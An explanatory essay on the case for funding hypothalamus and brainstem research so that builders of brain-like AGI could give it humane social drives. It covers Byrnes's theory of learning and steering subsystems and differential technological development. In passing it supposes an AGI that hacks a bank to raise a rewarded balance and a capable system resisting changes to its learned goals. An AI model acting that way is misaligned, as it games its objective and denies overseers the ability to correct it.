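# Funding research on the hypothalamus and brainstem to make brain-like AGI safer

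## The brain's learning circuits, its drive circuits, and the proposal to fund the second

Some AI safety researchers and neuroscientists want more money for research on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two regions deep in the brain that produce hunger, fear, parental care and other basic drives. Their main concern is the safety of a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. They think engineers may one day build one on the same principles as the human brain. Such a machine would need motives, and nobody today could write down the human motives that matter most to other people's safety, such as sympathy. If neuroscientists first worked out the circuits behind those motives, the builders would at least know how to put something similar in. The plan is a case of differential technological development, the idea that humanity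 should favour safety-enhancing technologies over dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces this idea to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom.

The proposal has three main proponents. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now an AI safety researcher at Astera, supplied the theory of the brain behind it. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, runs Convergent Research, which sets up time-limited non-profit start-ups to build scientific tools. He has brought the theory to a wider public in an essay for Asterisk and a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, one of those start-ups, which is trying to make brain wiring maps cheaper. In IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, he and Marblestone ask the US Congress for $150 million to map the wiring of small mammals' brains. Both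 men run organisations in the field that the money would support, which may bias their estimates of costs and benefits.

### Where the regions lie and what they do

The cortex is the folded sheet that covers most of the human brain. People use it to see, speak, plan and do arithmetic. The nearby hippocampus stores memories of events, and the striatum, a mass of cells deep in each hemisphere, helps to choose actions. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, helps to time and smooth movements. According to Byrnes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the cortex and striatum together make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent.

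The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. The hypothalamus, which is about the size of an almond in adults, sits just above it at the base of the brain. Together they keep the body alive. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, lists breathing, arousal, hunger, thirst, sleep, temperature and reproduction among their functions. Even reflexes that look simple need complex circuits. Swallowing is one of hundreds of coordinated muscle patterns, and it requires a circuit in the lower brainstem to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order and adjust to the animal's breathing so that food does not enter the airway.

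Some of this machinery works without the cortex. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes a brainstem circuit in mice that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. Other circuits act on the cortex. When the body runs short of food, cells in the hypothalamus cause hunger, reduce fertility, growth and pain, and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. People who think about AI are interested in this last effect.

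### How a reward function shapes a learner

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, high for good and low for bad. A program that learns by trial and error adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives.

Take a toy case, invented for the purpose. A simple program controls a creature that finds ten berries while a hungry companion cries beside it. It can eat all ten, or it can eat five and hand over the rest, which stops the crying. For each act the program keeps an estimate of how much reward the act brings. The estimates start at zero, and after every try the program moves the estimate halfway towards the reward it has just received:

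new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

The program can have one of two reward functions. The first gives one point per berry eaten. The second does the same but subtracts eight points if the companion is still crying at the end. Under the first function, eating everything scores 10, so the estimate for that act rises from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Under the second, it scores only 2, and the estimate rises to 1.75.

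| Act | Reward, first function | Estimate after three tries | Reward, second function | Estimate after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat all ten | 10 | 8.75 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Share five | 5 | 4.375 | 5 | 4.375 |

If the program then picks the act with the higher estimate, the first creature eats all the berries and the second shares them. Both creatures have the same learning code and the same berries, so a programmer who inspected only the learning rule could not tell which would be greedy and which considerate. With a third function that always returned zero, both estimates would stay at zero and the creature would keep choosing at random. Byrnes makes this last point about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, writing that with its reward fixed at zero it would emit random outputs and "won't start fighting for justice".

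The reward rules of real systems differ more in scale than in kind. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and Chen and Macosko point out that all its superhuman strategy comes from that short rule. Animals have a far longer rule that covers pain, thirst, itch, nausea and bitter tastes, and in humans, according to Chen and Macosko, also loneliness and embarrassment.

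The toy example leaves out the difficulty, because a programmer typed in the condition "the companion is still crying". A brain has to compute that condition from light and sound, with circuits that evolution built, before it can reward or punish anything. Researchers don't yet know which circuits do this for other people's distress, or how, and the proposal is to fund research to find out.

### The theory of two subsystems, and who disputes it

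Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their early output helps the animal no more often than chance and improves only with experience. An artificial neural network that starts from random settings fits this definition, as does a blank memory stick. He calls the parts that learn from scratch the learning subsystem. They are the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the cerebellum and most of the amygdala (a region known for its part in fear), and they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem, with a few small neighbours, do useful work from birth because the genome specifies what they do. He calls these the steering subsystem, since one of their jobs is to send the reward signals that train the rest. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run broadly similar learning algorithms, and the squirrel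 buries nuts because its brainstem rewards it for doing so.

In this theory, genes can fix the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns, but if Byrnes is right, they can't fix the content it learns. The genome can't specify which cells in a particular person's cortex will come to represent "colleague" or "debt", so it is a puzzle how an inborn circuit can react to anything involving colleagues. Marblestone's example in Asterisk is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents scientists.

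Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum and its extensions. Each receives signals from many learned patterns and learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to do, such as start goosebumps or crying. Connections that improve the prediction persist and the others fade. Laughter might develop this way. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh at a little danger in a safe setting, as in tickling. Over the years, the assessor for laughter learns which more abstract situations have the same mixture, until a joke can trigger laughter. Learned ideas can thus trigger inborn reactions, and those reactions feed back into what the person learns. Marblestone finds this persuasive but says that Byrnes's account of particular social instincts is incomplete both as biology and as an algorithm.

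Byrnes supports the claim that the cortex learns from scratch partly with work on newborns. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over only gradually. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a newborn who sticks out its tongue at an adult is imitating, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns do this. Byrnes also points to anatomy. The cortex looks much the same throughout although its areas do very different things, which would make sense if one general learner received different inputs in different places. And the cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to specify every connection. If the fine wiring is partly random, the cells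 that receive its output have to learn to interpret it.

Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes instead from having assumed the theory for years while explaining facts of neuroscience and psychology, without hitting a dead end. That is a reasonable basis for his own belief, but it should persuade other people less, because they can't easily check how many awkward facts needed an ingenious explanation.

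Byrnes acknowledges that the theory is not textbook consensus. He says most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. When he asked a veteran of the field for an up-to-date reference, the veteran suggested a 25-year-old book. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable ally, and Chen and Macosko adopt the division to explain why cell catalogues show the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain. He lists as critics the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The neuroscientist Tony Zador is also a critic. His *A critique of pure learning* (2019) argues that animals owe much of their behaviour to wiring that the genome specifies. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a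 single unit and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem in this respect.

Byrnes has moved the boundary between the two subsystems once. He first put the whole telencephalon (the cortex and the large structures beneath it) on the learning side, but in 2024 he took out the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum. The steering side also changes with experience. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes regards this as a counter that goes up, very different from a learner with millions of adjustable settings, though he grants that in principle there is a continuum between the two. He admits that his division resembles the old "triune brain" model, in which a mammalian brain grew around a reptilian one, but he rejects that model and its evolutionary story. He says both subsystems already existed in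 the earliest vertebrates.

The funding proposal would still make sense if the cortex had a fair amount of inborn skill, as long as the inborn part of social motivation sits mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The proposal would be much weaker if Pinker's side of the dispute were right about motives in particular, and concern for others depended on specialised modules in the cortex. A perfect map of the deep regions would then cover only part of what produces that concern. Chen and Macosko cite cases of people who felt shame, despair or extreme generosity when stimulated in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem) or the hypothalamus. These cases show that the deep regions can set off complicated feelings, but not that the whole feeling is made there, since the rest of the brain was still connected and could have contributed.

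### Brain-like AGI and the reward function its builders would write

Brain-like AGI means a general AI that works by the same principles of learning and motivation as the human brain. It need not be a copy of the brain, and engineers could arrive at one without studying neuroscience if those principles turned out to be the ones that work. Byrnes expects it to be a form of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of its actions, and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. Unlike today's chatbots, it would keep learning as it ran.

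Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscience writer who also divides the brain in two, has argued that the cortex by itself has no goals, so an artificial cortex is no more dangerous than a map on a table. This is Byrnes's rough paraphrase, which he admits may be a little unkind. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A system that gets things done needs something to pursue, so the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for a reward function, and somebody will have to fill it.

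He expects builders to choose the system's drives badly. Some drives, such as curiosity and perhaps an attraction to human speech, may be necessary for the system to work at all, at least early in training, so builders will include them. They will probably also add whatever gets the job done, such as a reward for raising the balance of a bank account, which would work until the system became capable of hacking the bank. He thinks human social drives are in neither group. High-functioning sociopaths can reason, plan and do science with social instincts very unlike other people's, so a machine could presumably be intelligent without typical human social instincts, and a team in a hurry would have no reason to wait for them. Even a team that wanted to include them could not do so at present, because nobody knows how the brain computes them.

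All of this assumes that AGI will be brain-like, and the proponents differ somewhat on how much that assumption matters. Byrnes treats the large language models behind current chatbots as a different class of algorithm, one that learns mostly by imitation, and doubts that they will reach general intelligence. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that if they do, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. Yet the proposal that Marblestone and Payne wrote for IFP offers its brain maps as a template for embedding "pro-social circuits in frontier AI models", which at present means language models. Byrnes's theory does not support that broader claim. The argument below concerns only brain-like AGI.

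### The argument in five premises

None of the three proponents sets the case out as a numbered argument. Put together from what they write, it has five premises:

1. Research on drives lags behind research on the cortex.
2. Knowing the circuits of social drives first would make brain-like AGI safer.
3. Cell atlases (catalogues of the brain's cell types), wiring maps, and studies of neuropeptides (small signalling molecules such as oxytocin) would supply that knowledge.
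4. The same research would help the builders of AGI much less than it would help safety.
5. Extra money would bring the knowledge forward soon enough to matter.

If all five hold, funding this research is a way to make brain-like AGI less dangerous. The first two come mainly from Byrnes, though Marblestone and Payne add that nobody has yet mapped the full reward circuitry of a single mammal. The third comes mostly from Marblestone and Payne. The fourth rests on Byrnes's view that the details of the cortex's learning algorithms do a great deal to make AI powerful and very little to make it safe. He would like everyone to stop working on those details until safety research has caught up. The fifth depends on when brain-like AGI arrives, which nobody knows. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could be less or more.

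The consequences of funding this research depend on which premise is false. If the first is false, the field already gets the attention it needs, and a donor would lose little except the chance to spend the money better. If the second, third or fifth is false, the research would still produce some good neuroscience, with uses in medicine, but would not improve safety. If the fourth is false, the money could speed up the development of dangerous machines.

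## What differential technological development asks for

The funding proposal depends on the claim that it matters whether people understand the brain's drives before or after they understand its learning algorithm. Differential technological development is the general version of this claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in a 2002 paper as the principle that people should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear developed sooner and biological weapons as late as possible.

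Bostrom preferred differential technological development to relying on bans because somebody will probably develop a banned technology if it is commercially valuable and needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny robot that copies itself. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) extends this worry into the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

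Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that the conjecture is strictly false, since there are more possible machines than anyone has the matter and time to build. He still finds it worrying for capabilities that somebody wants. His survey of past bans suggests they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and one authority can enforce the rule. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, partly because code is so easy to copy. A learning algorithm taken from the cortex would also be code, and very profitable, so a ban on it would probably fail in the same way.

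Nielsen thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. The proposal to fund research on drives uses only half of the principle, speeding up beneficial technology. Byrnes's wish for a halt to work on the cortex's learning algorithm belongs to the other half, slowing dangerous technology.

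In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom considers the objection that cutting a field's funding is futile because someone else will do the work. He replies that funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that these things matter too. He adds that scientists raise the futility objection when someone proposes a cut but almost never when someone proposes an increase, although the logic is the same. Likewise, if the conjecture is right, neuroscientists will some day work out the hypothalamic circuits of social drives without any special programme, and a donor can only make that happen sooner.

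### Neighbouring ideas

Bostrom was writing about technologies, whereas the proposal would fund knowledge. A post by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, clarifies the terms. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, coined *differential intellectual progress* for the wider idea of prioritizing risk-reducing knowledge over risk-increasing knowledge. They had in mind problems in decision theory and value theory, whose solutions would not be technologies. Understanding a drive circuit is the same kind of progress. That understanding becomes a technology only when somebody uses it to write a reward function, which a neuroscience grant does not pay for.

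A general slowdown is a different policy, because it delays every discovery without changing the order. Suppose neuroscientists would work out the cortex's algorithm in ten years and the social drives in twenty-five. If all neuroscience ran at half speed, these would take twenty and fifty years, and the gap between them would grow from fifteen years to thirty. The delay might still be useful for other reasons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that one more year before advanced AI would probably reduce the total risk, because alignment researchers (who try to give AI the goals its builders intend) would have longer to work. It also argues against a delay of centuries, because people could invent other dangerous things in that time.

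Others would rather speed up all of science. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), new technologies are expensive at first, so large groups can afford the newest defences while small groups are still using older weapons. On that assumption, permanently faster science makes people safer. The argument doesn't apply well to brain-like AGI, because a large, rich group could easily be the first to build it.

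Work that makes a system less likely to misbehave is safety research, whatever else it leads to. It also counts as differential development only if it brings the protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Nielsen counts successful alignment research as an example, but he and many others also argue that some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up superintelligence.

### What kind of protection a humane reward function would be

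Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted Bostrom's idea for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022), and published the peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses a related slogan, "def/acc", for defensive acceleration. *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists it alongside Bostrom's principle.

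Sandbrink and colleagues describe three ways in which one technology can lower the risk of another. A *safety technology* modifies the dangerous technology, as when a coal power station captures its own carbon dioxide. A *defensive technology* reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does with a virus. A *substitute technology* provides similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does for coal. The categories are not sharply separated. For example, Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive, although they are parts of the car.

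A humane reward function would be a safety technology, since it would be part of the AGI and change what the AGI pursues. Someone could call an AGI with one a substitute for a badly motivated AGI, but the two would share a learning algorithm and differ only in their reward functions. Knowledge of drives is a step towards making a humane reward function. Unlike a vaccine, which can protect people from a careless laboratory, a humane reward function would not protect people from a builder who leaves it out.

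Defensive technologies may not need every AI builder to adopt them, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of them because they would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. Sandberg also thinks controlling a smart system's motivations is far more feasible than keeping an unruly one locked up. If he is right, someone has to work on motivations, even though every builder would have to adopt the results.

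### Conditions a candidate must meet

Sandbrink and colleagues name two requirements. People must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and they must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. A useful third requirement for research on drives is that the results arrive in time for AGI developers to use them.

Foreseeing the effects means telling protective research apart from dangerous research. Sandberg thinks this is easiest when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. The toy creature with the berries is encouraging because its learning rule and its reward function were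 separate pieces of code. The two are harder to separate in a laboratory, because the same brain-mapping method can be useful for studying both.

Funders must also be able to speed up one kind of research without the other. Sandberg expects extra money to matter most in understudied fields, where researchers learn a lot from the first studies and later ones take more and more work to add anything. The standard examples of deliberately speeding up research are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which he thinks brought their results forward by at least a decade. But each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget during an arms race, so they are poor guides to what a research grant can do. He also warns that the approach fails when people see the funding as zero-sum. New money for the hypothalamus would therefore meet less resistance than money taken from research on the cortex,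 though taking it from the cortex would do more to change which is understood first.

Safety research also has to arrive in time. In the 1960s, the US began using code locks to prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons. Sandberg reports that the military resented the locks, that their introduction lagged for many years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. He draws the usual lesson of security engineering, that security should be built in from the start because designs and organisations adapt to whatever is already there. Adding safety late could be harder with AGI than with missiles, because a capable system that had already learned unintended goals might resist an attempt to change them. The research is therefore needed by the time builders set the motives of a system powerful enough to be dangerous, which may be years after neuroscientists publish the cortex's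 algorithm.

### What it would be worth to wait two years instead of fifteen

Extra funding could reverse the order, so that neuroscientists understand social drives before the cortex. It could also narrow the gap with the cortex still understood first, or change nothing.

Suppose that once neuroscientists work out the cortex's algorithm, they would need fifteen more years to understand the social drives without extra money, but two with it. These numbers are invented. Whether the thirteen years saved matter depends on how long engineers take to turn the algorithm into a dangerous AGI. For simplicity, the table ignores the time needed to turn knowledge of the drives into code.

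| Years from the cortex's algorithm to dangerous AGI | Drives understood after 15 years | Drives understood after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years too late | 1 year too late |
| 5 | 10 years too late | 3 years early |
| 20 | 5 years early | 18 years early |

If engineers need five years to build AGI once the cortex is understood, the funding gets them knowledge of the drives in time, even though the cortex still came first. If they need twenty, that knowledge would have arrived in time anyway, and the funding only adds years for testing. So narrowing the gap can help as much as reversing the order, provided that engineers need more than two years and less than fifteen. A reversal is more robust because the drives are understood first however fast the engineers work. But the margin has to be large enough to be useful, since understanding the drives a month before the cortex would be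 hardly better than understanding them a month after.

The case where engineers need only one year is harder to judge, because then even the faster programme is late. The benefit of being less late depends on the kind of danger. Existential risk researchers distinguish a *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from a *step risk*, which comes with a single transition. Suppose that each year in which powerful AGI exists without humane motives carries a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. The chance is 5 per cent over one year but 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent, over fourteen, so being one year late would be much safer than being fourteen years late. If instead the whole danger lay in the first system that builders switched on, both delays would be equally bad. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats AI as probably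 the largest step risk, and on that view being less late has no direct value.

The research could have indirect value because builders might wait for its results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that safeguards can be adequate even when AI changes faster than people can respond. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until better controls are ready. A company or government might wait one year for a result it knew was coming, but it is unlikely to wait fourteen.

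Rivals make it harder for a state to delay a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mathematically models states that can deploy such a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The paper contrasts this with highly adversarial rivals. Shortening the gap between being able to deploy a technology and knowing how to reduce its risks is therefore worth more when competitors are on tolerable terms, because someone has to be willing to wait.

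If the money changes neither date, it has no value for safety. Bringing both dates forward by the same amount would be worse, because the drives would still come fifteen years after the cortex and all other safety researchers would have less time.

### Solar power and the missile shield

Solar power is the best case for the principle. Its supporters explicitly developed it as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because those fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Early solar panels cost too much to compete. But Sandberg cites Swanson's law, an improvement curve in which the price of a module falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubles. After ten doublings, the price is about 11 per cent of the original. The early funding worked because it started this process.

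Solar power also arrived very late, after fossil fuels had spread across the world. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) included the claim that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, but the revised abstract of December 2023 omits it. Late help works for the climate because the damage builds up with each tonne of carbon dioxide, which makes it a state risk. Late help would work less well against a machine that could do irreversible harm soon after its release. Solar panels also had the advantage that buyers had a selfish reason to choose them once they were cheap. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers bear an obvious, immediate risk, as with airliners, and badly when the harm is distant or falls on others. The buyer of a brain-like AGI might not pay extra for its sympathy with strangers.

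A technology that looks purely defensive can also have an aggressive use. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield to protect the US from long-range missiles. Nielsen recounts that many analysts objected because peace between the nuclear powers depended on each being able to retaliate, and a country with a working shield could strike first without fearing the response. They also worried that the Soviet Union might do something rash while the shield was being built. The US never built the full shield, so these worries remained predictions.

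The case supports the idea that order matters, but it makes the label "protective" look doubtful. Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the danger from a technology can depend on the order of development, such as whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles. Knowledge of social drives could have an aggressive use too. Someone who knew how the brain produces sympathy might be closer to knowing how it produces spite, or how to make people trust a machine that doesn't deserve it.

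### The difficulty of predicting uses

Nielsen's main objection to the principle is that people often can't say which technologies are protective. Some well-informed people have told him that devices connecting brains to computers are obviously protective, because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others find them obviously dangerous, because companies or governments could use them to influence people's thoughts. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it would help with nanotechnology and other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree.

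Some technologies cause harms that nobody foresaw. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Nielsen counts as a case of the market reducing a risk. CFCs were non-toxic and did not burn, but they were so stable that they reached the stratosphere and damaged the ozone layer, according to BRINK, a news site on business risk. Experts can also miss the military uses of research. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist, worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in the stealth bomber project.

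Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but not hopeless. Solar power is fairly obviously good, and a new, long-lived environmental poison is fairly obviously bad. He thinks protective technologies are easiest to judge when they act directly on the cause of the problem, and hardest when they have many uses and indirect effects. By this standard the proposal is mixed, because a reward function acts directly on an AGI's motives, which are the source of the danger, but a wiring map of a whole mammal brain is a resource that anyone can use for many purposes. The case is therefore stronger for a grant to study how one social drive works than for a grant to map the whole brain.

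In their revised abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues describe differential technological development as one way to generate options, which people should then assess more broadly, and not as a substitute for wider governance. Nielsen wants independent people from diverse backgrounds to regularly reassess whether a line of work still counts as protective.

That advice matters more because a single funder can act alone. Sandberg regards this as a strength when the project is good, since it can go ahead even if every other funder wrongly rejects it. But one over-optimistic donor is also enough to start a project that is a mistake. A careful donor would therefore consult neuroscientists and AI researchers other than the proposal's three proponents, and would do so again after any large advance in understanding the cortex.

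## How far research on drives lags behind research on the cortex

The first premise rests on a claim Byrnes made in 2023, that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks they care about the hypothalamus and brainstem only in the tiny spots that connect directly to those learning circuits. One such spot is the ventral tegmental area, a patch at the top of the brainstem whose cells send the signalling chemical dopamine to the striatum and cortex. Researchers who approach it from the learning side study how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, but Byrnes wants to know how the brain works out the reward signal in the first place. In the berry example, he would like someone to study how a brain could tell that the companion is crying, rather than how the program updates its estimates.

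Byrnes offered this as an opinion and didn't count researchers, though he knows the literature well and has probably read hundreds of papers that trace connections between brain regions. His claim is also about gifted theorists, not about research on drives as a whole. They could be ignoring the hypothalamus while plenty of other people publish on it, in which case a donor should fund theorists rather than every kind of research on it. So it helps to look at papers, data, money, people and theories separately.

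### Papers

Simpson, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Brain*, searched PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, for the names of 197 regions in a mouse brain atlas. Nine regions had 75 per cent of the publications. On average, each of the nine had about 63 times as many as each of the other 188.

Neuroscientists have studied some brain regions much more than others, but the cortex is not the only well-studied one. Simpson and colleagues list the hypothalamus, hippocampus and cerebellum among the regions on which neuroscience has historically concentrated. These regions are fairly large and have distinctive shapes, so early anatomists found them easy to study, and later researchers continued where earlier work had produced findings. However, the hypothalamus also controls many of the body's hormones, so a paper can mention it without covering drives.

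In *Large scale structure-function mappings of the human subcortex* (2018), Keuken, van Maanen and colleagues made a similar count for the human subcortex, which is everything beneath the cortex and about a quarter of the brain. They took the names of 424 structures from the official anatomical terminology and, in June 2017, searched PubMed for human studies that also mentioned brain scanning or electrical recording. They found 37,367 papers on 145 of the structures and none on the other 279. Five names (thalamus, striatum, putamen, pons and caudate nucleus) accounted for 57 per cent of the papers. The striatum, which includes the putamen and caudate nucleus, belongs to the learning subsystem, and Byrnes also puts the thalamus, the cortex's main relay station, there. Of the five, only the pons is in the brainstem. Appetite was one of the psychological topics that came up for relatively few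 structures.

This fits Byrnes's picture, but some of the gaps come from the search terms. The search for the ventral tegmental nucleus returned a single paper because scientists call the region the ventral tegmental *area*, a name missing from the official list. The search also found nothing on the periventricular nucleus, although surgeons frequently implant electrodes there to relieve severe pain. Keuken and colleagues suspect a bias towards larger structures that show up better on scans, but they couldn't measure it because they had no volumes for many of the smaller ones. They also left out the cortex, so their count shows which deep structures get attention but can't be used to compare the deep brain with the cortex.

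*In vivo Probabilistic Structural Atlas of the Inferior and Superior Colliculi*, a 2019 mapping study, contrasts the many papers on the auditory and visual areas of the cortex with the little work on the brainstem and thalamic nuclei that also process sound and sight. So researchers seem to prefer the cortex even among regions that serve the same senses. But this comparison comes from people introducing a new tool for the neglected nuclei, who may have had reason to stress the neglect, and it covers sensory nuclei rather than drive circuits.

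Nobody appears to have published a count comparing research on drives with research on the cortex's learning. Literature-mining software could produce one. *Text mining for neuroanatomy using WhiteText with an updated corpus* (2015) describes a program that finds brain regions in titles and abstracts and extracts the connections between them. *Knowledge mining of brain connectivity in massive literature based on transfer learning* (2024) describes a system that checks each search term against a dictionary of synonyms and abbreviations, which should prevent mistakes like the one with the ventral tegmental area. A search for "cortex" alone would still count some papers about stress hormones as research on the brain's cortex, because the word also names the outer layer of the kidney and of the adrenal gland.

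Sorting papers by research question would be harder. Dopamine cells are in the brainstem, but papers on them are often about learning. The researcher would also have to decide what to divide the number of papers by. The hypothalamus is so small that, per cubic centimetre, it may be one of the better-studied parts of the brain. That wouldn't help Byrnes much, because how much is left to find out about a region doesn't depend on its volume.

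### Scans of the human brain

People who argue that the deep brain is neglected often cite its absence from brain atlases. An atlas labels the parts of a brain scan, and a structure without a label is hard to study in living people. Bazin, Alkemade and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-contrast anatomical subcortical structures parcellation*, wrote that standard atlases for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) showed only 7 per cent of the more than 450 nuclei, or clusters of cells, in the human subcortex. *A probabilistic atlas of the human ventral tegmental area (VTA)* (2021) gives the total as 455, so 7 per cent is about 32 nuclei.

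The second of these papers also shows why the figure is weak evidence of neglect. Researchers interested in learning do care about the ventral tegmental area, a deep region, yet there was still no precise atlas of the whole of it from 7-tesla scanners, which are much stronger than the usual hospital machines. The region is very hard to see. Bazin and colleagues measured it at about 250 cubic millimetres in young adults, against roughly 10,700 for the striatum. When trained experts outlined the same structure by hand, their agreement was 0.90 for the striatum and 0.57 for the ventral tegmental area, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap.

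Even software built to fill the gap can leave out the hypothalamus. The tool that Bazin and colleagues made labels 17 structures, including three fluid-filled cavities and two bundles of nerve fibres, but not the hypothalamus. They say that others can add structures if experts can outline them reliably, so the difficulty of outlining the hypothalamus may again be part of the reason.

The 7 per cent figure is also out of date. *Fast segmentation with the NextBrain histological atlas* (Puonti, Nolan and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool based on a newer atlas that draws on slices of brain tissue. *Reduced volume of neuromodulatory brainstem nuclei is associated with early hallucination-related vulnerability* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease, used NextBrain and a second atlas to estimate the size of brainstem nuclei from ordinary scans of about seven minutes each. On those scans, a structure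 of 250 cubic millimetres fills only about 250 of the image's small cubes, so the software assigns probabilities based on where the atlas shows a nucleus usually lies. Researchers can now study many more deep structures than in 2020, though apparently nobody has recalculated the percentage.

The new cell atlases cover the whole mouse brain, including its deep regions, but the best-known wiring map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

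### Money, people and theories

There seems to be no published count of the money, people or theories devoted to each field. Money would be the most practical place to start. NIH RePORTER, a public database, lists the projects that the US National Institutes of Health fund, with an abstract and a yearly cost for most of them. Researchers could search it for brain regions and add up the costs, but the answer would depend heavily on how they sorted the grants. Suppose, as an invented example, that a search found $300 million for the cortex and striatum and $100 million for the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that $60 million of the second sum paid for work on how dopamine affects learning. Sorting the grants by brain region would show learning getting three times as much money as drives, while sorting them by research question would show it getting nine times as much, $360 million against $40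 million.

Other biases would be harder to correct. Grants for Alzheimer's disease would inflate the total for the cortex and hippocampus without funding research on how those regions learn, and grants for obesity would similarly inflate the total for the hypothalamus. Applicants write abstracts to persuade a health agency, so a project on how mice care for their pups may look like one on postnatal depression. The database also leaves out most private and foreign money.

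The BRAIN Initiative, the US government's main programme for new neuroscience tools, would be especially hard to divide between research on drives and research on the cortex. Many of its grants pay for methods that work on any part of the brain, and its budget has recently fallen, so the result would also depend on the year chosen. Two BRAIN grants supported Chen and Macosko, whose article is largely about why the steering subsystem deserves more study, and that money could count under either heading.

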